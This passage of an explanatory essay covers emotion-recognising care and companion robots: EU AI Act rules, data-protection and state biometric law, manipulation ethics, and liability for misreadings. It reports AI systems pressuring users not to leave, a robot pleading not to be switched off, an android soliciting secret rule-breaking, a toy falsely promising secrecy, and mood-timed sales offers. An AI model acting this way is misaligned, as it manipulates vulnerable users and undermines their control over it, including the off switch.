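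The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers therapeutic use of a medical device with a CE mark, which signals that a product meets EU requirements. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so a shop cannot use it to prevent theft. An employer may not look for burnout or depression, or monitor general stress, though it may detect dangerous levels of stress in someone who handles hazardous chemicals.

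### A tutor, a therapy robot and a hotel robot

A school may not use a robot tutor that watches pupils' faces and switches to a game when it detects boredom. The Commission lists boredom as an emotion and gives inferring students' interest and attention as an example of what the ban covers. The ban does not apply if parents buy the same tutor for homework, but it does if the school requires a pupil to use it at home. A homework club that awards no certificates is probably not covered, though a child is no better able to refuse there than at school.

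The maker could keep the game but trigger it another way, such as after three wrong answers in a row. The robot may even track where a pupil is looking, which the European Commission allows in online exams as long as the software does not infer emotions. Relabelling "bored" as "tired" would be less convincing. Fatigue is a physical state rather than an emotion, and drooping eyelids can be a sign of either fatigue or boredom, but a tutor that responded to tiredness with a more exciting game would be treating it as boredom.

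The ban has a real drawback in classrooms, because a robot tutor that noticed frustration might help a shy child who never raises her hand. But a child may also scowl when she is concentrating, and she cannot leave the classroom. The Commission does allow emotion recognition in role-play, for example to train actors or teachers, if the results cannot affect anyone's grades. A maker of robot tutors might argue by analogy that readings are harmless if they don't affect grades, but it would be relying on an allowance that appears in the guidelines and not in the Act.

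The ban allows a therapy robot in a clinic to practise facial expressions with autistic children and read theirs. The child is neither at work nor at school there, and the European Commission places care robots and other systems used in the medical field outside the ban. But the therapist is at work, and the camera may catch her face too. The clinic must take precautions against reading staff and ensure that any unavoidable readings do not harm them. The same applies to the night nurse in Mrs Keller's room. If her annual review took into account the robot's record of how tense she sounded, the care home would be breaking the ban.

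To use the same robot, the child's school needs the medical exception. The Commission gives helping students with autism as an example of a medical reason, but the robot must still be a CE-marked medical device. If it is, and a clinician recommends it for this child in sessions of limited length, the school can probably use it. The same hardware sold as a classroom aid would be illegal there. The school may use the readings only for the therapy, so it may not put them in his report. It also may not leave the robot running all day, because the robot would then read his classmates' emotions without any need.

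The condition about medical devices is useful because software easily misreads autistic people. To get a medical device certified, its maker has to produce clinical evidence that it does what it is supposed to do.

A harder case, which the European Commission also has in mind, is a tool that helps an autistic pupil understand how other people feel. The tool reads the emotions of classmates, who have no medical need of their own. The exception seems to cover it because it is used for a medical reason, but the classmates give up some privacy for the pupil's benefit, so the school should at least not store the readings of their emotions.

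A hotel may use a reception robot that detects impatient guests and calls a manager, because the ban does not protect customers. The Commission gives the similar example of a call centre that detects callers' anger so that staff can cope with it. The robot's camera also sees the receptionists. As with the clinic, incidental readings of staff are tolerable if the hotel's aim is to read guests and it takes precautions, such as giving staff a badge that makes the robot skip them. The hotel breaches the ban once a manager opens a report saying that the evening receptionist seemed unhappy with guests.

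The hotel might instead average the guests' moods for each shift and rank the receptionists by the result. It would then infer only the guests' emotions, so Article 5(1)(f) would not apply as the Commission reads it. But AI systems that evaluate workers' performance are high-risk under another heading of the Act, and guests who arrived in a bad mood would lower the receptionists' scores.

### High-risk status and the new dates

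Emotion recognition that is not banned is high-risk under Annex III, point 1(c). High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. If the provider cannot rely on official technical standards, an outside body must assess the system.

These duties would address several of the faults in today's software. Training data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on, which for a care robot means older and disabled people. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions, but this is of limited help because a maker could report agreement with observers' labels instead of with people's own reports. A care home should ask what the figure was measured against and how many alerts were false in homes like its own.

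Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose little risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover robots that profile people, and a robot that keeps a record of someone's moods almost certainly profiles them. Involving a human does not change the classification either. The European Commission treats a smartwatch that reads its wearer's mood as high-risk even if nobody else sees the result. A robot that deletes its readings within a second would therefore still be high-risk, despite the strong argument that it intrudes little on the privacy of a person who is alone.

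The European Parliament and Council changed the Act's dates this summer through the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Their reasons were that technical standards were late and that national governments had been slow to set up the bodies that assess products.

| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
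| 2 August 2026 | The duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI and that it reads emotions |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for emotion recognition and other Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* points out that the general date for high-risk systems had been 2 August 2026, so emotion recognition gained sixteen months. Makers fairly complained that they could hardly prove compliance with standards that did not exist. But the delay means care homes will go on installing robots for more than a year before anyone has to meet the accuracy and data requirements.

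Some robots may never have to meet the high-risk rules. The law firm Mayer Brown explains that systems already in service before December 2027 will be covered only if their design changes significantly after that date. Companion robots change often, because their makers send updates and can swap the language model. A new voice is probably not a significant change, but a new program for reading faces probably is. Makers will have an incentive to claim that even the new program is a minor change, and to launch before the deadline. Mayer Brown finds it unclear how the new dates affect public authorities, which could matter to a care home run by a town council.

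The 2028 date applies to a separate route to high-risk status, for AI that protects people's health or safety in products such as toys and medical devices. The Omnibus narrowed this route by excluding functions that only provide convenience or assistance. A toy robot that comforts a child would therefore not be high-risk by this route, but it would be under Annex III if it read the child's emotions from their face. The Omnibus also moved machinery, which can include robots, to a group of products whose AI requirements will be set through legislation specific to those products.

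### What people have to be told

A robot like Mrs Keller's triggers two duties in Article 50 that are easy to confuse. Article 50(1) requires the provider, normally the maker, to design the robot so that people know they are interacting with an AI system. Article 50(3) requires the deployer, such as the care home, to tell people that it is using an emotion recognition system on them.

The provider can skip its notice if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that the robot is artificial. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly. Visible mechanical parts strengthen the case for obviousness, but providers must consider everyone likely to meet the robot, and they cannot use the exception if those people include some, such as children or people with cognitive disabilities, to whom its artificial nature is less obvious. For example, the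 Commission says that the provider of a robotic companion pet that looks very like the real animal and imitates how a pet behaves with people must give the notice.

The panda robot An'an is a less clear case. A care home resident with dementia who spends her days with it may not realize that it is a robot, even though a visitor would.

A notice in the manual or the terms of use is not enough, nor is a sound signal alone. For a voice robot, the Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start. One notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders where a system deals with vulnerable people or where users may become attached, as with AI companions. The robot must also tell the truth when somebody asks what it is. This duty would not have prevented Eiliko from saying "Your secrets are safe with me", because it was answering a question about data.

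Reminders work badly for some of the people they are meant to protect. Mrs Keller may forget each one within minutes, or be upset every time she hears that the cat on her lap is a machine. The Commission wants disclosures to fit the audience and avoid needless disruption, which would allow a gentle answer when she asks and a clear notice for her family.

The notice under Article 50(3) must reach everyone exposed, including each new visitor, no later than when their exposure begins. The European Commission gives the example of a sign at every entrance to an exhibition room, which could easily be adapted for a bedroom door. Lena needs a version that a nine-year-old can follow, such as "This robot tries to guess if you are sad."

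The AI Act requires the care home to say that the system is operating, but not why, who sees the readings or how long it keeps them. The spoken notice imagined earlier, in which the robot adds that the nurse can see its notes, goes further than Article 50(3) requires. A notice also does not make the reading lawful, so a school that put up a sign about its boredom detector would still be breaking the ban.

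According to the Commission, these duties apply to robots already in use on 2 August 2026, even if the high-risk rules never apply to them. Mayer Brown says the duties apply to systems placed on the market after that date, so some companies may have received different advice. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms it is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €150,000. Anyone affected can complain to the national authority.

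### Nobody has to warn Mr Brandt's guests

In a private home, often nobody has a duty to announce emotion recognition. That duty falls on the deployer, defined as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. When Mr Brandt's sister visits and the robot reads her face, he does not have to tell her. The maker has to ensure that she knows it is an AI system, but not that she knows it reads emotions. She may have fewer rights than a visitor to Mrs Keller in the same position, because the robot belongs to her brother and not to a care home.

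The exemption makes sense because policing how people use gadgets at home would itself intrude on privacy, and few owners would know they had legal duties. But it is easier to justify for a person who makes fake videos of his family, one of the European Commission's examples, than for a machine that keeps reading every visitor's emotions by default.

The duty to inform applies again if the facts change slightly. If Mr Brandt regularly lets a room to paying lodgers and the robot stands in their hallway, his use is no longer purely personal. If a home-care agency supplies the robot and decides what it is for, the agency is the deployer and must inform his guests. A paid carer is at work in his flat, so an agency that used the robot to check whether she sounded cheerful would fall under the workplace ban, although Mr Brandt would not.

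The robot's maker may also be a deployer. The Commission says that one company can be both provider and deployer, and that authority over a system means responsibility for the decision to use it and for how it is used. A maker that only sells the robot does not have that authority, but one that collects the readings on its servers and uses them for its own purposes, such as reports to insurers, arguably does. Regulators would have to adopt this argument before it helped anyone, and a maker could avoid it by leaving the readings on the robot.

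A simpler fix would be to require the provider to build the announcement into the robot, just as Article 50(1) already requires it to build in disclosure that the robot is an AI system. The provider knows when the camera and software are running, and it can write one announcement for every home. The high-risk rules will improve the product from December 2027, but the duties they place on deployers will not reach Mr Brandt, for the same reason that the notice does not.

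### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data in the EU, defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does. Under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. A mood score computed from a face without trying to identify the person can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

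The GDPR gives special protection to certain categories of data, including biometric data used to identify someone. If the robot recognises Mrs Keller's face to greet her by name, its template of her face gets that protection. A note that she seemed miserable does not get it automatically, though she would probably mind its disclosure more. The note may still be protected as health data, another special category. A year of readings that suggests depression, or a log of agitation in a dementia patient, very likely qualifies as health data, but a single remark that someone looked annoyed probably does not.

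A reading about an identifiable person is personal data even without special status. The company needs a legal ground for processing it, must say why it is using it, and must respond to requests to see or delete it. These rules apply whether the reading came from a face or from words, so the GDPR would cover a profile like Lucy's if she lived in the EU.

In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority used these ordinary rules to fine a bank 250 million forints, then about €670,000. The bank had recorded its customer service calls and used software to detect callers' emotions and certain keywords. The software ranked the calls so that staff could decide which dissatisfied customers to ring back. Customers knew about the recording, but the bank had not properly told them about the voice analysis or given them an effective chance to object. The bank argued that it had a legitimate interest in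 keeping its customers and working efficiently. The authority rejected this and held that only freely given, informed consent could justify analysing the callers' emotions.

Under the AI Act, it would not in itself be illegal for the bank to analyse its customers' emotions. Since August it would have had to tell them about the analysis, and from December 2027 the software would have to meet the high-risk rules. The GDPR imposed a stricter condition years earlier, consent, although one national authority's view of consent does not bind the others. A hotel that wants to analyse its guests' emotions should still take that authority's decision seriously, because guests who can't check in without being analysed have not consented freely.

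The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity, but only for the person who carries it out. The company that receives the recordings from Mr Brandt's robot remains responsible for them, so his sister can ask what it holds about her. To do so, she has to know that it may hold something, and the company has to be able to find it. If the entry reads "female visitor, irritated, 4.10 p.m.", the company may be unable to tell that she is the visitor without collecting her name or face, which would leave her with less privacy than before. If the readings never leave the robot, no company holds them, so she has no company to ask.

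### Biometric law in American states

The United States has no general federal equivalent, but several states regulate biometric data. The strongest law is the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which Illinois passed in 2008. A company must give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue without proving harm beyond the violation itself, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the state's biometric law.

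It is uncertain whether the Illinois law covers emotion recognition. Software that reads expressions usually maps the geometry of the face, which fits the statute's wording. But in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California held that the law does not cover numerical descriptions of faces that cannot identify anybody. That reading resembles the GDPR's, and it would exclude a robot that estimates mood but never recognises faces. Courts in Illinois need not follow it. A federal judge there allowed a case to proceed against HireVue, which job applicants accused of using software to analyse their faces in video interviews.

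Illinois law might protect Mr Brandt's sister more than European law does. It applies to any "private entity", a term that includes individuals, and has no exemption for households. She would be unlikely to sue her brother, but if the maker's servers received a scan of her face, she could sue the maker for not having her written release. Mrs Keller might get less protection, because the law excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting.

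## Deception and manipulation

The rules above mostly govern how a company collects readings of people's emotions and whom it has to tell. How the company uses those readings is a separate problem. If a robot detects that Mr Brandt is sad when he is alone late at night, its maker could use that reading to comfort him or to sell him something.

Someone who persuades Mr Brandt gives him reasons that he can weigh and reject, while someone who deceives him causes him to believe something false. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits his judgement. Deception is one way to manipulate him, but a robot can also do so without telling him anything false, for example by repeating a true offer every evening until he is too tired to refuse.

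Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires an intention to deceive, which matters for robots, whose designers may only have wanted them to seem pleasant. They also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. This definition covers a secretly timed sales offer but leaves out guilt trips, which often work on people who can see what is happening.

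### Choosing the moment and measuring the effect

Salespeople, nurses and spouses use a person's mood to judge when to raise a subject, and a robot can do the same routinely. It can read the person's mood, suggest something, read the mood again and record whether the person followed the suggestion. After a few hundred rounds, its software can estimate which message works on that person in which mood. The companion robot ElliQ already scores whether a moment is good for an interruption, so a maker that wanted to manipulate users would mainly have to change what the score predicts.

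A maker can profit from timing offers to users' low moods even if its robots read those moods inaccurately. Suppose people are low half the time, and accept a subscription offer 12% of the time when they are low and 4% when they are not. A maker that times its offers at random sells to 8% of users. If its robots instead make offers at moments they label "low", and only 60% of those labels are correct, the maker sells to 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 4% = 8.8%.

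For Mr Brandt, such a reading is barely better than chance, and no nurse should rely on it. A seller that uses these readings to time offers across 100,000 robots gains 800 extra subscribers. A false alarm takes up a nurse's time that another resident needed, whereas a badly timed offer costs the seller almost nothing. The inaccuracy of emotion reading is therefore a good argument against relying on it in care, but it gives people much less protection against its use in sales.

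The company's software could target sad people without anyone deciding that it should. If engineers instruct it to maximise subscriptions and give it the mood scores as an input, it will use any link between sadness and subscribing.

### Three uses of the same sad evening

Suppose first that the robot tries to cheer Mr Brandt up by saying that he sounds low and asking whether he would like to hear Benny Goodman. Music does not give him reasons to be happier, so in a sense it bypasses his judgement, but he decides whether to hear it. He loses that choice if the software learns which records raise his scores and plays them without asking whenever the scores drop. He may want to be sad, for example on the anniversary of his wife's death.

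Suppose a man has skipped his blood-pressure tablets for two days. His robot can remind him and repeat what his doctor said about strokes, which is persuasion whatever his mood. But if the software has learned that he gives in more easily when he is low, it might wait for such a moment and have the robot say, "I'd be so lonely if anything happened to you." That is manipulation, even though the tablets are good for him. He may have stopped taking them because they make him dizzy, and if the robot pressures him into taking them anyway, his doctor may not find out about the dizziness.

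He can make the evening pressure acceptable by choosing it himself. If he tells the robot one morning to nag him when he is tired, and can cancel the arrangement, the nagging follows his judgement instead of bypassing it. He has to know what he is choosing, including that the robot will time its nagging by his mood.

A robot might use a user's sadness to sell him a premium subscription with a longer memory. Even if every word of the offer is true, the timing alone makes it manipulative. One test is whether the approach would still work if the robot explained it aloud. "You sound low, would you like some music?" still works because it already gives the reason for the offer. If the robot said "I'm offering this now because sad people say yes more often," the user would probably refuse the subscription. Guilt can work even on people who see through it, so a second test is whether the user would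 approve of the method the next morning.

It is safer for makers to keep mood readings out of sales altogether. Selling to sad people is not always exploitative. Florists sell wreaths to the bereaved, and offering Mr Brandt the subscription on a bad evening might be a kindness if it included calls with a grief counsellor. But a florist waits for customers to come in, while the robot is in his home and can detect when his resistance is lowest. If mood readings were kept out of sales, the robot could still mention the counsellor and let him sign up the next day.

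### Does a robot that says it cares deceive anyone?

*In the hands of machines?* (2006), a paper on aged care by Robert and Linda Sparrow, objects even to a robot that sells nothing and only says, "I care about you." The Sparrows argue that older people have social and emotional needs that only someone who really cares can meet, and that a resident who is happier because she thinks a robot loves her is happy because of a mistake. They call it unethical to try to replace real social contact with a simulation. They also predict that care homes under financial pressure would use robots to save on staff, so residents would see fewer people.

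The objection about mistaken happiness applies only to people who are mistaken. Mr Brandt may enjoy the robot's kind words as he enjoys a novel, knowing that nobody means them. Mrs Keller may believe them on a bad evening, but carers often go along with the false beliefs of people with dementia rather than, for example, tell a widow again that her husband has died. The prediction about staff is a stronger objection because it would hold even if the robots fooled nobody. A care home can also check it by counting the hours staff spend with residents before and after the robot arrives.

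In *Granny and the robots* (2012), Amanda and Noel Sharkey list deception and infantilisation among six concerns about robots in elder care, but accept that robots could also help older people. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021), they argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intended it to, because they judge deception by the false belief the robot creates. They consider this deception wrong when it does harm, for example if a family leaves a vulnerable relative alone with a robot because it seems to understand her.

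In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), John Danaher separates three things that a robot can mislead people about:

| What the robot misleads people about | Example | Danaher's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The world outside it | It says that the pharmacy is closed when it is open | Deception of the ordinary kind, which is sometimes justifiable |
| An inner state that it lacks | It says "I care about you" | Not best understood as deception |
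| A capacity that it hides | It closes its eyes while a camera goes on recording | Betrayal |

His view of the second kind rests on what he calls ethical behaviourism. Nobody can look inside another person's mind, so we infer that a friend cares about us from what she says and does over time. If that evidence is enough for friends, Danaher argues, it should be enough for a robot that behaves the same way.

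One problem is that we have evidence about robots that we don't have about friends. An engineer can read the instruction that makes the language model sound caring, and a later update can delete it. Danaher could answer that parents also teach children to be kind, and we don't call their kindness fake.

But the behavioural test is demanding. A friend who cares about Mr Brandt puts his interests first even when that is inconvenient. A robot fails the test if it says it cares and then offers him a subscription because he is sad, or stops talking to him the day his payment bounces. Whether "I care about you" misleads him therefore depends on how the company treats him over months, which he can't judge on the evening he hears it.

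A promise of secrecy is easier to judge. Eiliko's assurance that a reporter's secrets were safe was a false claim about where the conversations went. It also hid the toy's ability to pass them on, which Danaher would call betrayal. Mr Brandt could probably accept learning that his robot has no feelings, since he never quite thought it had any. Learning that a stranger had read what he told it about his wife would be much worse.

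### What people tell robots and do for them

Several experiments have tested how readily people go along with a robot. *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (Aroyo, Rea and colleagues, 2018) describes one modelled on social engineering, the confidence tricks that criminals use to get passwords and money. The researchers left each of 61 Italian adults alone in a room with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. For a few minutes, the robot made small talk and asked for details such as the participant's birth date, pet's name and boss's name, much like the questions websites ask when someone forgets a password. 92% of the participants answered every question.

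The participants then had 20 minutes to find five hidden eggs and win €7.50, and the robot gave reliable hints whenever they asked. The 37 who succeeded were offered the chance to look for a sixth egg, which would double their money if they found it and lose them all of it if they didn't. The robot said they should try. All 37 gambled, and 21 lost.

These results are less dramatic than they sound. The study did not test what happened when a person asked the questions or when nobody recommended the gamble, and participants said they would have told a person the same things. They were also in a research institute, gambling with money they had only just won. But five of them said they felt more open with the robot because a machine cannot have ulterior motives. They were mistaken, because the experimenters had written its questions to extract this information.

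Aroyo also worked on an experiment in Japan with an android that looks like the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. It gave 16 people a lesson and then made increasingly improper requests, asking them to go behind a forbidden curtain, delete recordings, shred confidential papers and keep it all secret from the experimenter. On a scale where 100 means obeying every request immediately, they scored 75 on requests that the group rated as socially inappropriate and 90 on the others. Nine of the 16 kept the secret. Afterwards the participants felt closer to the robot but rated its integrity lower, so people can warm to a robot while trusting its character less. These results may not generalize, because the group was small and the robot looked like a famous professor.

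A robot can also influence people by displaying emotions. In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues had 85 people, nearly all of them students, plan a week and play a question game with the small humanoid NAO. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled what it said. A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. NAO begged about half of them not to, saying it was scared.

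Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the robot plead not to be switched off left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. Those who switched it off despite its plea hesitated for 10 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds when it made no plea. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious, or afraid of doing something wrong. Whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike beforehand made no significant difference to the choice. But people liked the chatty version better, and those who liked the robot more felt more stress afterwards.

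Most people did switch the robot off after knowing it for ten minutes. But the off switch is an owner's last resort for privacy, and a robot that pleads every time makes the switch harder to use. A robot that detected a person's hesitation could plead harder at that moment and would presumably succeed more often, but the experiments did not test this because none of their robots read emotions.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

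The best evidence that commercial products put emotional pressure on their users comes from chatbots rather than robots. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps by having a language model play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges, in 200 conversations per app. Flourish, a wellness app, never pressured the user to stay. The other five did so in 374 of 1,000 replies, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some role-played holding the user back.

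The audit does not show whether anyone designed these replies. A language model could have learned clinginess from the stories it was trained on. But Flourish's record shows that a company can prevent such replies.

In an experiment by the same researchers, 1,161 American adults chatted with a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. After a friendly farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages. When Jessie said she wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The other four replies used more aggressive tactics and also kept people longer than the friendly farewell. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. Among those who went on writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about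 it. In a further experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after a five-minute chat.

Some of these tactics may drive customers away. Another 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange from a fictional company's app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 70 after a needy one and 74 after one that pretended to grab the user by the arm. After the teaser it was 43, although readers recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. These results give companies a commercial reason to avoid clingy replies, but not to drop the teaser, which kept people longest.

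The robot Miko uses a similar tactic, showing disappointment when a user says goodbye. A robot that tracks gaze could do this earlier, when a child first looks towards the door.

### Attachment and dependence

People grow fond of robots, and this does some good. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Wendy Moyle and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial with 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. Some residents had sessions with PARO, a robotic seal, some had the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and the rest had their usual care. Residents looked at and talked to the working seal more than the disabled one, and it gave them more pleasure than usual care did. A standard questionnaire on agitation showed no difference between the groups. PARO responds to touch and sound, but it does not label emotions and cannot tell anyone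 that it loves them, so a robot can comfort people without doing either.

van Maris (2021), in *Ethical Implications of Artificial Expression of Emotion by Social Robots*, looked for harm from robots that do display emotion, through surveys, laboratory experiments and repeated sessions with older adults. Her findings suggest that both deception and attachment may have occurred, but that they had little impact on the participants. This is some evidence against the Sparrows' worry, at least for people who see a robot in a study. It says less about someone who lives with one for years.

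The evidence on chatbots and loneliness is mixed. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which companion chatbots reduced loneliness because users felt heard. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use.

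Mr Brandt is attached to his robot if he would miss it, and dependent on it if he gives up other things for it, such as his card club, or cannot manage without it. Even attachment that does him no harm can give the maker power over him, because the more he would miss the robot, the more he will pay to keep it. Knowing that the robot is only a machine may not prevent attachment, as *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025) also points out.

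Companies can also take a companion away. In December 2024, Embodied, the maker of the children's robot Moxie, ran out of money and told families that their robots would stop working. There is more research on the loss of a chatbot. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analysed discussions in five Reddit communities about AI companions. Users' reactions depended partly on whom they held responsible, whether the loss seemed final and how human the companion had seemed. No major platform had designed a proper ending. The paper proposes that companies give users a clear farewell and steer them towards other people. Robot sellers could plan for this before the first sale.

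### The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if the technique also has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and causes them significant harm or is reasonably likely to. In the Act, distorting behaviour means impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision so much that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made.

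Article 5(1)(b) covers people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Exploiting the vulnerability is enough, even without a manipulative technique, but the conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm still apply. Bundesnetzagentur gives the example of an AI toy that encourages children to complete dangerous challenges. Mr Brandt's age could bring him under this rule, but his loneliness alone would not, because the European Commission's guidelines treat loneliness as something that anyone may experience.

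Most of the cases above would not meet the Act's requirement of significant harm. According to its preamble, harm can be physical, psychological or financial and can build up over time. Losing his savings would be significant harm, but a €10 monthly subscription is not. Two extra minutes of conversation hurt nobody, though a year of the robot talking him out of seeing his friends might hurt him. A regulator would need the robot's logs to prove that. Pressure to take a tablet he needs probably does not meet the requirement either, since it is more likely to prevent harm than cause it.

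Consumer law fits the subscription better. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, knowingly exploiting a misfortune grave enough to impair a customer's judgement counts against a trader. The directive does not require significant harm.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

China regulates dependence directly. Five government agencies issued rules on human-like AI services in April, and the rules took effect on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). They cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

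Providers may not pander to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. They may not use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or design a service to replace real social contact. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation, which rules out the responses to goodbyes described in the companion-app audit. Providers must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. They may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and they must give older users guidance and prominent warnings about risks.

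Some rules meant to prevent manipulation require a provider to respond with calming content when a user shows extreme emotions, and to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact when someone's life is in danger. To comply, the provider must monitor how its users feel, at least from their words, and this kind of monitoring makes manipulation easier.

The companion rules do not mention robots. A talking companion robot seems to fit the definition, but a panda robot that only plays music probably does not imitate a person. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describes separate standards for humanoid robots that cover physical safety and responsibility. The maximum fine under the companion rules is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), far below the EU's €35 million. Regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which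 a large company would fear more.

### American state laws

American states have concentrated on children and suicide. By June 2026, 11 states had passed chatbot laws (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026). New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are talking to AI (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). California's law took effect in January 2026. It exempts voice assistants only if they neither maintain a relationship over several conversations nor produce replies likely to stir emotions, so it seems to cover companion robots such as ElliQ.

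Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and let individuals sue for damages, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Washington's law restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. These include asking for purchases presented as necessary to keep the relationship going, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The offer of a longer memory to Mr Brandt closely resembles this technique, but he is 78 and the rule covers only minors. Just Security argues that the United States should learn from China and treat emotional dependence as a risk for all ages, ideally in federal law.

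States went further this autumn, but again for children. In September, California passed a package of laws that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Chatbot developers there must also assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits.

In October, New York banned a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, starting 1 January. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that penalties could include damages, the shutdown of the chatbot and the destruction of data. Levy adds that Congress has done little to regulate AI and that President Trump has warned states against doing so.

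In November, New York also enacted a five-year ban on selling toys with AI chatbots (Dent, 2026, *New York state bans AI chatbot toys for kids*). The ban would probably cover talking robots such as Miko 3. Children there could still talk to a companion chatbot on a phone, subject to the October rules.

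## Who is responsible when a robot misreads someone

When a robot misreads someone, it is harder to say who is responsible, because usually nobody wanted the error. By contrast, a company that times its offers to a widower's saddest evenings chose that timing, or at least the sales target that led its software to it. Torras, in *Ethics of Social Robotics*, warns that misreading a person's mood could put her in danger, for example if the robot then fails to call an emergency service.

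Suppose Mrs Keller stumbles on her way back from the bathroom on Friday night. She cracks her hip but gets back into bed. Moving hurts, so she lies still, clenches her teeth, draws back her lips and hums. The software scores her face at 0.1, her voice at 0.1 and her words at 0, so her distress score is 0.08, far below the 0.6 that would trigger an alert. A list on the night nurse's phone shows her as "content". The care home stopped its two-hourly rounds when the robots arrived, and the nurse, who has nineteen other residents, visits residents when she gets an alert. The morning shift finds Mrs Keller at seven, and she has surgery about eight hours later than she could have.

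### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who ask who was responsible for that night may want to know what caused the delay. The causes were the robot's reading, the missing rounds and perhaps a loose rug. Or they may want to know who is to blame, meaning who did something wrong without a good excuse. Mrs Keller's daughter may also want to know who owes her an explanation, which she can demand from people she does not blame. Somebody also has a duty to prevent it from happening again.

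The person to blame when a robot misreads someone and the person responsible for preventing it from happening again can be different people. For example, an engineer who joins the robot's maker after the robot misreads someone's distress didn't cause the error and deserves no blame for it. But if she takes over the software that detects distress, she has a duty to prevent a repeat.

Traditionally, a person is to blame only if she had knowledge and control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives (Matthias 2004, *The responsibility gap*). Most people would add that ignorance excuses only someone who could not reasonably have found out. So a maker that never tested its software on people in pain cannot defend itself by saying it did not know how the software would perform on them.

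### What each party knew and controlled

The designer wrote the formula that combines the three scores and chose the word "content" for low results. The fault lies in that word, since no usable alert threshold would have caught a score of 0.08. A low distress score means only that the software detected no distress, and a designer who knew how loosely faces and feelings are linked should have written that instead. If her manager overruled her, much of the blame is his.

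The maker had the most control over the robot, because it decided whom to test it on, what to write in the manual, and whether to sell it for use at night with no staff in the room. If it knew that the software often misread people in pain and didn't say so, it deserves serious blame. It might argue that it sold an emotion reader and never promised to detect pain, which the European Commission's guidelines class as a physical state. This defence is fair only if the manual said plainly that a resident listed as "content" might be in severe pain.

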